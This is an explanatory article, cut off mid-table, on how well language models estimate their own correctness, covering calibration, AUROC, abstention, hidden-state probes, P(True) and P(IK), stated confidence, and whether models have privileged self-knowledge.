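# Language models' estimates of their own correctness: calibration, abstention and the role of privileged self-knowledge

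## What it means for a model to assess its own answer

A language model is a neural network that continues text, and people now use such models to answer questions on almost any subject. Wrong answers tend to be as fluent as right ones, so it helps to have a correctness estimate for each answer, meaning any score meant to rise with the chance that the answer is right. Engineers can use this score to attach a probability to the answer, or to withhold the answer when the score is too low. The target model is the model whose answers they want to judge.

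*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that two models that are each right 90% of the time can differ greatly in usefulness. One may give its wrong answers low confidence scores, while the other scores them as high as its correct ones. Researchers disagree about where the information in these scores comes from. A model may have access to something about its own workings that no outsider has, or it may rely only on what any capable reader would gather from the question, such as its difficulty.

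### From a question to a marked answer

Suppose someone asks a model, "Which town did the goalkeeper Emil Varga come from?" Varga is an invented second-division player from the 1970s who has a short encyclopedia page and appears in a few match reports.

The model's software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest as a running sum. The vector at each token passes up through the layers of the network, and every layer adds two things to it. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at "Varga" can come to reflect that he is a goalkeeper and that the question concerns a town. A feedforward block then works on that one vector alone, in a step that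 some researchers compare to looking something up in memory. For layer ℓ:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attentionₗ + feedforwardₗ

The vector h is the hidden state (also called the activation), the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. It often has a few thousand entries.

At the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the final token into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 5, 4 and 3, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

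If the model answers "Szeged", a person, or a program with a list of reference answers, marks the answer right or wrong. A correctness estimate is a prediction of that mark. The steps above don't compute the chance that the mark will be "right", so estimating it takes a further step. The 0.67 is the probability that a given token comes next. A low value may only mean that the sentence could open in many ways ("He came from", "Varga was a native of"), even if the same town is by far the most likely in all of them.

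### Before the answer, from the answer and after it

Once the model has read the question, and before it has written anything, the hidden state at the question's final token already exists. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something, here correctness, from hidden states. To build one, a researcher runs the target model on a few thousand questions, grades the answers and saves the hidden state for each question. The simplest probe is a logistic regression, which learns one weight for each entry of the hidden state:

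estimate = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Training the probe does not change the target model. The researcher then tests the probe on questions it has not seen. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, built probes of this kind at every fifth layer.

An estimate made before the model answers does not need hidden states. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict from the question's text alone whether a given target model would answer correctly. With or without hidden states, the estimate is of the target's chance of answering correctly, since there is no answer yet to inspect.

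The token probabilities become available when the target writes its answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but every extra token makes the product smaller, so a long answer gets a lower probability than a short one with the same content. A common remedy, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe, is to take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens in the answer. Multiple-choice questions are easier, because the probability of the answer's letter can serve as the score. A probe can also take the hidden states at the answer's tokens as input.

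A model can be given a completed answer as text and asked to assess it. In the P(True) method, the prompt contains the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The estimate is the probability the model assigns to the token "yes". A prompt can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Another method samples several answers to the same question and counts how often they agree.

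Estimates made after the answer can use more evidence. Xiao and colleagues separate three amounts: the question alone, the question with the bare answer, and the question with the full response, including its phrasing and any reasoning. The extra evidence also changes the task, because a reader who knows that Varga came from Pécs can mark the answer "Szeged" wrong without knowing how the target arrived at it.

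### Ranking, probability and action

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) splits a model's "knowing what it knows", which people often treat as one ability, into three properties of a confidence score, each of which can fail without the others failing.

One of them is ranking, or whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

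Calibration is the match between stated probability and observed frequency. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The most common measure, expected calibration error, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. Low calibration error doesn't mean that a model's scores show which answers to trust. In Grimbly's example, a model that is right on 30% of questions and reports 30% confidence on every one has almost no calibration error. Conversely, a model that scores every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98 separates them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but if half its answers are wrong, it is badly calibrated.

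Abstention, or selective answering, means withholding an answer when the correctness estimate falls below a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 54 of them right has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 10%.

No threshold helps the model that always reports 30%, since any threshold makes it answer either every question or none. For the model with scores of 0.99 and 0.98, a threshold of 0.985 removes every error. But an engineer who read those scores as probabilities and chose a threshold of 0.9 would remove none of them. So abstention needs good ranking, and calibration makes the threshold easier to choose.

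A model that scores its own answer also needs a way to act on the score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from psychology between monitoring, where a system assesses its own processing, and control, where it uses that assessment to decide what to do next. A model's hidden states can carry information about the quality of an answer, yet the model can still give the answer without using that information.

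### Two reasons for a low score

Suppose the target model's answer, "Szeged," gets a score of 0.2. One possible reason is that few documents mention Varga, so any model that learned from public text is likely to answer questions about him incorrectly. Anyone who reads the question can guess this. Information that is available to any capable observer is a shared signal. The standard examples are a question's topic and difficulty.

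Another possible reason is specific to this model. Varga's page may have been in its training data, but the model may still have failed to retrieve the town, even though another model of the same size retrieves it easily. The target model's hidden states could contain traces of the failed recall that can't be inferred from the wording of the question. A self-specific signal, or privileged self-knowledge, is information about the target model's correctness that is in its own internal states and that an outside observer cannot recover.

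The two reasons are hard to distinguish because obscurity can cause failed recall. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied a similar case to Varga's, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. Then they searched the model's hidden states for directions that separate the two groups. The labels are specific to the model tested, but the players that a small model knows are presumably mostly the famous ones, so a direction that separates the groups could track either the model's recall or fame.

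Ashuach and colleagues conceptually divide a hidden state into a public part, such as the question's domain, and a private part, such as whether retrieval from memory succeeded. Nobody can measure the two parts separately, so the evidence has to come from comparisons.

### The swap test

The basic comparison is to have another model predict whether the target model's answers are correct. If it does so as well as the target, the experiment has not shown that the target has any special knowledge of its own correctness.

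The comparison is fair only if both predictors have the same evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes what it calls the standard test, which is to train the target model to predict its own behaviour, train a second model on the same data about the target, and see which predicts better. Because both models learn from the same data, any advantage for the target must come from something other than that data.

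A model can also predict correctness well without self-knowledge. One that knows more about football will be better at marking answers about footballers, whoever wrote them. Xiao and colleagues therefore had two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, each learn to predict its own correctness and the other's. A generally stronger predictor should do better on both sets of answers, whereas private knowledge should give each model an advantage on its own. They also ran a version that hid the answers from both predictors, so that knowing the correct answer would no longer help a predictor spot a wrong one.

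A tie in the swap test doesn't show that the target lacks privileged access. The outsider could be making up for its lack of access by understanding the question better, or the self-specific signal could matter on so few questions that it disappears in the average. A win for the target can also mislead if the outsider was a poor predictor. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, therefore set a demanding standard: the model's access to its internal states must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeper's temperature, and the sleeper wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. Although the report is about the sleeper's own body, anyone in the room could have made it by reading the thermometer.

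### Privileged access in philosophy

The idea behind the test predates language models. *Varieties of Privileged Access* (Alston, 1971) describes the common view that a person's knowledge of their own thoughts and feelings is different in kind from anyone else's knowledge of them, and superior to it. Alston complained that philosophers rarely specified the kind of superiority. One kind is infallibility, which means that a person's beliefs about their own mental states cannot be mistaken. Another is indubitability, which, in the sense he thought worth keeping, means that nobody could have grounds for doubting those beliefs. He argued that being unable to doubt something is no advantage in itself, since small children often cannot imagine that their parents are wrong. Similarly, a model that reports 99% confidence in everything has no advantage just because it never expresses doubt.

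Gertler (2015), in *Self-Knowledge*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two claims in the phrase "privileged access", that knowledge of one's own mind is especially secure and that people sometimes get it by a method only they can use. For example, you can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face or your words. The entry's 2026 revision cites Gilbert Ryle's opposing view that this difference is at most one of degree, because each of us is always present to observe our own behaviour. A model that had learned from a long record of its own graded answers would be in roughly the position Ryle describes, and so would any other model with the same record.

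The analogy is limited because whether Varga came from Szeged is a fact about the world, not a state of the model. The model could at most have privileged access to something that bears on the answer, such as a failed retrieval. It could also estimate its correctness without using any such access. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the world, not your own mind. Similarly, a model asked to check "Szeged" may just work on the question again, which any other model can also do.

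### Whose internals?

Comparing a model's internal states with text is easily confused with comparing them with another model's internal states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses the first comparison, defining strict privileged access as the case where a model's internal states encode a quantity that an observer cannot reliably recover from the input and output texts. If a probe on the target model's hidden states beats a predictor that reads only the question, the hidden states have provided something that this predictor could not extract. But hidden states also encode the question in a very convenient form, and another model's hidden states encode the same question, so the probe's advantage might not depend on which model's hidden states it reads.

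The other comparison is between a self-probe and an external probe. A self-probe predicts whether the target model's answer is correct from the target's own hidden states, while an external probe predicts this from the hidden states of another model that has read the same question. Ashuach and colleagues used two kinds of external model, a language model of similar size to the target and an embedding model, which turns text into vectors and doesn't write answers. If the self-probe outperforms the text predictor and only matches the external probe, then hidden states are useful for estimating correctness, but there is still no evidence of a signal specific to the target's own hidden states.

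Even a clear win for the self-probe would fall short of introspection as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) understand it in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. A language model uses its hidden states in everything it computes, including when it classifies a film review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. For Singh and colleagues, the model would also have to represent something about its own states, for example that it had guessed an answer. A probe is trained by an engineer and is not part of the target model, so its success leaves open whether the model itself uses the same information.

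## Predicting correctness from a model's internal activations

### Building a correctness probe

Training a correctness probe requires questions with known answers. They should be hard enough that the target model gets a fair number wrong, since the probe learns from both right and wrong answers. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used 60,000 questions from TriviaQA, a public trivia collection, to test six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers avoided multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess would count as a right answer. Each model answered with its most probable token at every step, and the researchers checked the result against the reference answer.

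For each question, they saved the hidden state at the question's final token. Each layer produces its own hidden state, so they had to choose a layer. They set aside 10,000 trivia questions, trained a probe at every second layer (every fourth in the larger models) and kept the layer with the best AUROC. Probes on early layers did badly, and performance levelled off about halfway up the model. The best layer was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 76 of 80 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

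Fitting the probe means finding the weights w and the constant b in p = σ(w · h + b), where p is the estimate. The usual procedure starts from arbitrary weights and computes p for every training question. It adds up penalties of −log p for each right answer and −log(1 − p) for each wrong one, shifts the weights slightly to lower the total, and repeats. If the hidden state for the question about Emil Varga gives w · h + b = −1.4, the estimate is about 0.2. A probe with thousands of weights can easily fit chance patterns in its training questions, so researchers often add a penalty for large weights.

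Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a simpler method. They averaged the hidden states of the questions a model got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as w. A question's score is how far its hidden state lies along w. The scores aren't probabilities, but they are enough to compute AUROC, which depends only on how the questions are ranked. The method found a usable direction from only 160 questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of 48,540.

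Researchers must then test the probe on questions it has not seen, which is easier to get wrong than it sounds. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that an earlier paper on the same model had inflated results because it built several examples from each source item and split them at random, which put close variants of the test examples in the training data. Keeping all examples derived from one question on the same side of the split removes the problem. A harder test uses a different dataset, since a probe trained on trivia may have learned something specific to trivia.

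### Estimates from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probes on trivia and tested them on five other kinds of question. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on an OpenAI model's text embedding of the question, without using the target model's hidden states. The ranges below cover the six target models.

| Test questions | AUROC, probe | AUROC, text predictor |
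|---|---|---|
| Trivia not used in training | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| School mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text predictor outperformed the probe on trivia for five of the six models. On most of the other datasets, the probe usually did better, often by a wide margin. The researchers conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's own competence that the wording of the question lacks.

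The transfer is real, but it may not require privileged self-knowledge. The text predictor may have learned which trivia topics a model tends to fail on, which doesn't help with birth years. The probe may have found something broader, such as how familiar the subject of the question is. Familiarity would carry over from trivia to cities, and an outsider could estimate much of it too. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those with the highest scores were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. An external probe would be a fairer comparison than a text embedding.

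Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions even though they were prompted to answer. The probe gave those questions its lowest scores, below the questions that the models answered incorrectly. So the probe's direction seems to track something like confidence, and it is related to whether the models answer as well as to whether they are right.

The trivia probes did well on sums such as 5 plus 2 but scored close to chance on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps. A direction trained on GSM8K itself classified about two-thirds of the answers correctly, compared with half for the trivia direction, so the hidden states did hold some relevant information in a different form. Another possible reason for the poor results is that the probes read the hidden states at the question's final token, before the model has done any of the working. Whether it will make a mistake in a later step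 may not be determined by then.

### Estimates from the answer

When a probe reads the model's answer instead of the question, the choice of token matters a lot. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) defines such "exact answer tokens" as the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct, and uses a language model to identify them.

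The experiments covered four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten datasets, with no restriction on answer length. The figures below are AUROCs for two of the models. Winobias tests for gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to. The last column uses the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens instead of a probe.

| Model and dataset | Probe, end of question | Probe, last token written | Probe, exact answer | Lowest answer logit |
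|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The correctness signal in the model's activations was strong just after the question, faded as the model wrote, and peaked at the exact answer. This makes sense if the early signal reflects the general chance of success on such a question and the later one reflects whether the particular answer is right. Predicting correctness at the answer instead of just after the question helped most in mathematics.

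These probes transferred badly between datasets. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others, most results were above chance, but the lowest answer logit, which needs no training, did about as well in most cases. This weakens the earlier view that above-chance transfer is a sign of one universal encoding of truth. The probes transferred mainly between tasks that need a similar skill, such as recalling facts. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) found that the results of much earlier work, which had trained probes on artificial true and false statements, held up only partly on more realistic text that a model had written itself.

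In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. A probe that had learned only to recognise hard questions could do no better than a random pick, because all 30 answers were to the same question. The chosen answers were more accurate than the model's usual answer on all three datasets. For some kinds of question, including ones where the model mostly gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one, the gain was 30 to 40 percentage points. The hidden states therefore carry information about the answer as well as the question. That information may not be exclusive to the model, though, since an outsider who knows the right answer could also pick it out.

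### Estimates during reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before their final answer, and they often reach an answer, then go back over it and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could predict from the model's hidden states which of these intermediate answers are right. They split each chain wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the intermediate answer from each piece and judged whether it was correct. The probe's input was the last-layer hidden state at the last token of the piece. They allowed the probe one hidden layer, but in many cases a linear probe was good enough.

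Probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH (a set of competition problems) and 0.67 on KnowLogic (a set of logic puzzles). They were also well calibrated on the datasets they were trained on, with expected calibration errors of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.07 respectively. The MATH probe had an AUROC of 0.83 on GSM8K, but the GSM8K probe reached only 0.56 on KnowLogic. On AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, the MATH probe still had an AUROC of 0.76, but its calibration error rose to 0.28. A probe applied to harder problems may therefore still rank answers usefully even when its probability estimates are no longer accurate.

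Part of the signal appears before the intermediate answer. On MATH, the probe classified 79% of pieces correctly at its best. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower a tenth of the way into a piece and 10 points lower halfway through, and most of the remaining improvement came just before the answer. Some of the information seems to arise only as the model works, which is consistent with the failure of question-only probes on GSM8K.

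Zhang and colleagues then ended the model's reasoning once the probe's estimate passed 0.85. The model wrote 24% fewer tokens and got 88.2% of the MATH problems right, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. For similar savings, accuracy was 87.4% with the probe and about 82.5% when the model was stopped after a fixed number of intermediate answers. The researchers conclude that the model encodes whether it is right but doesn't make full use of this information. The experiment shows that the model often kept going after an outside classifier could detect that it was finished. But a fixed count is a weak baseline, and a second model reading the same working might also have detected when to stop.

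### Recall and truth

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones might be detecting recall rather than correctness. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned about the subject. Recall usually produces right answers, so a probe that detects recall can appear to detect correctness. But recall can also produce wrong answers. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", and that association can lead a model to say correctly that he taught there or falsely that he was born there.

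To test this, the researchers had two models complete 12,293 factual sentences. They ran each sentence again with attention from the subject's name blocked, so information about the subject could not reach the point where the model produced its answer. If the model's output probabilities changed a lot, the answer had depended on the subject. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

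A probe on the last token's hidden state distinguished correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. The figures for Mistral were similar, at 0.92 and 0.63. The researchers also tried to train Llama 3 to decline questions it would get wrong. It declined 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors after training on errors of that type, but only 33% of questions that led to associated errors after training on those.

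The researchers selected the associated errors by measuring how much the model relied on what it had learned about the subject, so these errors were bound to resemble correct recall in at least that respect. This may partly explain the result, but two scores that played no part in the selection also failed on these errors. Performance fell from 0.86 on unassociated errors to 0.49 on associated ones for the probability of the answer's token, and from 0.87 to 0.48 for the subject's popularity, measured in monthly Wikipedia page views. The probe's 0.69 is clearly better than either, so the hidden states do seem to contain some information about truth beyond recall and popularity, though a simple probe can extract little of it. The tests covered only short factual completions.

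Earlier results from Orgad and colleagues are compatible with this. Their probes had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions on which a model gave widely varying answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer.

On the errors that probes catch well, the popularity score, a count of page views, reaches an AUROC of 0.87 and the probe reaches 0.93, so an observer with no access to the model can detect these errors nearly as well as the probe. Associated errors made up 16% of all Llama's errors in this dataset, but their share was larger among well-known subjects. In roughly the most popular third of the range, 14% of completions were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. People probably ask about famous subjects more than obscure ones, so a probe's AUROC on a dataset full of obscure names may overstate how well it would do on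 the questions people ask.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about famous people and 10% of questions about obscure people, and a test contains equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only whether the person is famous gives every famous name the same score and every obscure name the same lower score. If one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one is about a famous person and the wrong one about an obscure person 81% of the time. The scores tie in another 18% of draws, and AUROC gives each tie half credit. The probe therefore has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it provides no information beyond what a list of famous people would.

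The useful quantity is how much the estimate improves when the hidden states join everything else the engineer already has. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about computer security. Their baseline drew on five kinds of information that don't require hidden states:

- which answer the model gave
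- surface features such as its length
- its full text or the text of the chosen option
- token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples
- the prompt

They trained a logistic regression on each kind and another to combine the five scores. They then added a sixth score, from a probe on the hidden states, and compared the AUROCs.

In the open recall task, the model received a description of an attack technique or a software weakness and had to give its catalogue identifier. The other task was multiple choice. In the multiple-choice rows below, the baseline includes the model's full response.

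| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, open recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The probe had its highest standalone score, 0.944, on the task where it added least to the baseline. Anyone who saw only that score would have expected a much larger gain. Li and colleagues got their best result for Qwen on open recall by turning each identifier into a separate statement and taking the hidden states from that statement. This raised the probe's standalone score to 0.978, but the gain over the baseline was still only about 0.004.

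The small gains on recall should be interpreted with caution. The marking only checked whether an identifier existed in the catalogue, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness counted as correct. The same identifiers could also appear in both the training and the test data, and for Qwen the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. The baseline may therefore have partly learned which identifiers the model tends to invent. It also left almost no room for improvement. Dividing each gain by the distance between the baseline and a perfect score of 1 gives about 14% for both models on recall and 16 to 17% on multiple choice. By this crude measure, the two tasks look much more alike.

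Hidden states may still work better for multiple-choice questions, and *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap* (2025) offers a possible reason. It trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first was more accurate than the model's own answers, and the second often predicted the model's choice with more than 90% accuracy. So hidden states can indicate one option while the model picks another, and a correctness probe could use that disagreement.

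The gain from hidden states depends heavily on the baseline, and leaving information out of the baseline can make them look more valuable. When Li and colleagues removed the token probabilities and repeated samples, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell to 0.568 and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.257. The final estimate, at 0.825, was still worse than before those inputs were removed. Adding Llama's full response to its baseline cut the gain from 0.060 to 0.039.

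However, a small gain doesn't show that the model lacks privileged self-knowledge. Token probabilities and repeated samples come from the target model, so any private information it has about its own failed recall may partly show up in them.

### Reading an answer before it arrives

Kirin tested how much a probe can predict from the start of a model's reasoning, and compared the probe with classifiers that read the same text. The model was Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. It runs the same 48 layers four times on every token, so a probe can use hidden states from each pass. The model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown given a few facts and rules.

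An earlier version of the experiment cut each response just before the line with the final answer, and the result was wrongly described as a forecast. In 56% of the responses Kirin later checked, the model had already stated the correct conclusion in its reasoning, so the probe may have been assessing an answer the model had already given. The new version used only the first 48 tokens of each response and excluded responses that had stated an answer by then.

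On the first set of questions, the probe, which uses the model's hidden states, reached an AUROC of 0.758. Surface features, here the probabilities of the 48 tokens so far, gave 0.515. A word-count classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short strings of letters in the prompt and those tokens, reached 0.641. Kirin also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model built for classifying text, on the same tokens, and it reached 0.770, slightly above the probe. That result was not very stable. Marking the first final answer in a response instead of the last lowered DeBERTa's score to 0.523 and raised the probe's slightly to 0.777.

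Question difficulty accounted for much of the probe's remaining advantage over the baseline. For a second set of 1,164 harder questions, Kirin gave the baseline six facts about each question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline then scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, which is 0.053 above the baseline alone. The 95% interval for that gain runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so it is unclear whether the hidden states added anything.

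Comparing a right and a wrong response to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. On the second set, the probe scored the right response higher in 74% of 73 test pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. The hidden states evidently contained information about the particular attempt.

The two sets of questions gave different results on whether the text also held this information. Over all the pairs in the first set, the probe beat DeBERTa by 0.096, with an interval from 0.029 to 0.163, which suggested that a text reader could match the probe across questions but not between two responses to one question. The lead did not reappear in the second set, where DeBERTa got 72% of the 73 test pairs right and tied with the probe at 74% over all 237 pairs. Even the word-count classifier got 75% of the test pairs right. The second set deserves more weight because it was larger and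 Kirin had fixed its main probe test in advance. Information that a reader can recover from the model's own words is by definition not a self-specific signal, even when it concerns a single attempt.

Much of this information seems to be about how early a response commits to its answer. In 78% of the pairs in the second set, the wrong response committed sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly and only 52% of the others. It ranked 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on a related version of the Ouro model, neither of which is clearly above chance.

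Kirin also compared the probe with a baseline that counts how many of four completed responses agree. Adding the early probe to this baseline made no measurable difference to the choice of which answers to withhold. The probe's advantage is that it needs only 48 tokens of one response, so using it could avoid generating the other three.

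## Asking a model how confident it is

Many commercial models expose neither their hidden states nor their token probabilities, so engineers often ask the model for an estimate instead. There are three main ways to ask. In P(True), already described, the model judges a given answer. In P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the model learns to make an estimate from the question alone. In the third, the model states its confidence in words or as a percentage, and this is the only estimate available to an outsider who has access only to text.

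### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) introduced P(True) and P(IK), using Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options and the model only had to give a letter. P(True) turns any answer into such a question. After the model has answered "Szeged", a new prompt shows it the question about Emil Varga with "Szeged" as the proposed answer, and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. If the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to "(A)", then P(True) is 0.3.

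Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 0.5 and was poorly calibrated. Adding worked examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers to the question before asking about one of them also helped, but less for long answers such as computer programs. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than the model's answers overall, and the difference grew with model size.

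A model that judges an answer in this way has no record of having written it. Kadavath and colleagues point out that language models typically can't distinguish their own tokens from ones that somebody else put in the prompt. P(True) is therefore more like grading an answer than remembering how it was written. Answers from smaller models were easier to judge, whatever the size of the model judging them, possibly because a model tends to assign high probability to its own mistakes.

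To train P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 of them were right, the model learned to output two-thirds for that question. They added a small output layer that reads the hidden state at the question's last token, as a probe does, but trained the whole model with it. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated and reached an AUROC of 0.86. The training carried over well to arithmetic (0.93) but poorly to school mathematics problems (0.62) and to guessing the last word of a passage (0.61). Training on four kinds of task, including the passages but not the mathematics problems, raised the AUROC to 0.75 on the mathematics problems and 0.85 on the passages.

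P(IK) also changes with other material in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, but rose to 78% when the prompt included the Wikipedia article on the Idaho hall.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) only measures how hard a question is for anyone. They trained two 12-billion-parameter models to estimate P(IK). The models had the same design but had learned from different text. On 1,476 trivia questions, one model was right and the other was wrong. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions that only A got right and 0.41 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.48 on the questions that only B got right and 0.41 on those that only A got right. General difficulty can't explain both differences, because it is the same for both models.

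However, another model might learn as much from the same graded answers, so the researchers also trained each model on the other's record. After training, A and B predicted A's answers equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.863. Self-prediction had a small advantage only for B's answers, where B reached 0.872 and A reached 0.846.

### How a stated confidence arises

When someone asks a model for its confidence, as a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain", the model might work it out then, or it might have already assessed the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these two possibilities, mostly on trivia questions with Google's Gemma 3 27B. The prompt consisted of the question, the answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. At each position, the model can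 attend only to the text up to that point, so the hidden state at the line break can't reflect the instructions that follow.

The researchers found a direction in the hidden states that separates high-confidence from low-confidence answers, and added it at one token at a time. Adding it at the line break raised or lowered the model's confidence rating, most strongly around layers 21 to 25. Adding it at the final colon affected the rating at later layers, around 30 to 35, and adding it one token after the line break had no effect. The researchers then replaced the hidden state at the line break in a high-rated question with the one from a low-rated question. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Swaps between two high-rated questions didn't produce this drop.

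In a shorter version of the prompt, the researchers blocked attention from the colon to the line break, and about 21% of the ratings changed. Blocking the colon's direct attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. The assessment therefore seems to form as the model processes the completed answer, stay at the line break and reach the colon later. Most ratings didn't change, so other routes may also contribute, and the researchers describe this one as dominant rather than exclusive.

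The assessment also reflects more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%.

### Predicting the verdict and predicting the mark

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) then asked what else the hidden state at the line break predicts. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, got 75.5% right and rated its confidence. Next, they showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct (Y or N), and had it answer again.

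Stated confidence predicted whether the first answer was right no better than the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens did (AUROC 0.74 versus 0.76). It was much better at predicting the model's own Y or N verdict. Log-probabilities alone predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.83. Among wrong answers, where the verdict matters most, log-probabilities did no better than chance (0.48), while stated confidence reached 0.74.

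A probe at the line break did even better. The middle column below combines measures that don't require hidden states, such as log-probabilities and stated confidence.

| What is predicted | AUROC, other measures combined | AUROC, probe at the line break |
|---|---|---|
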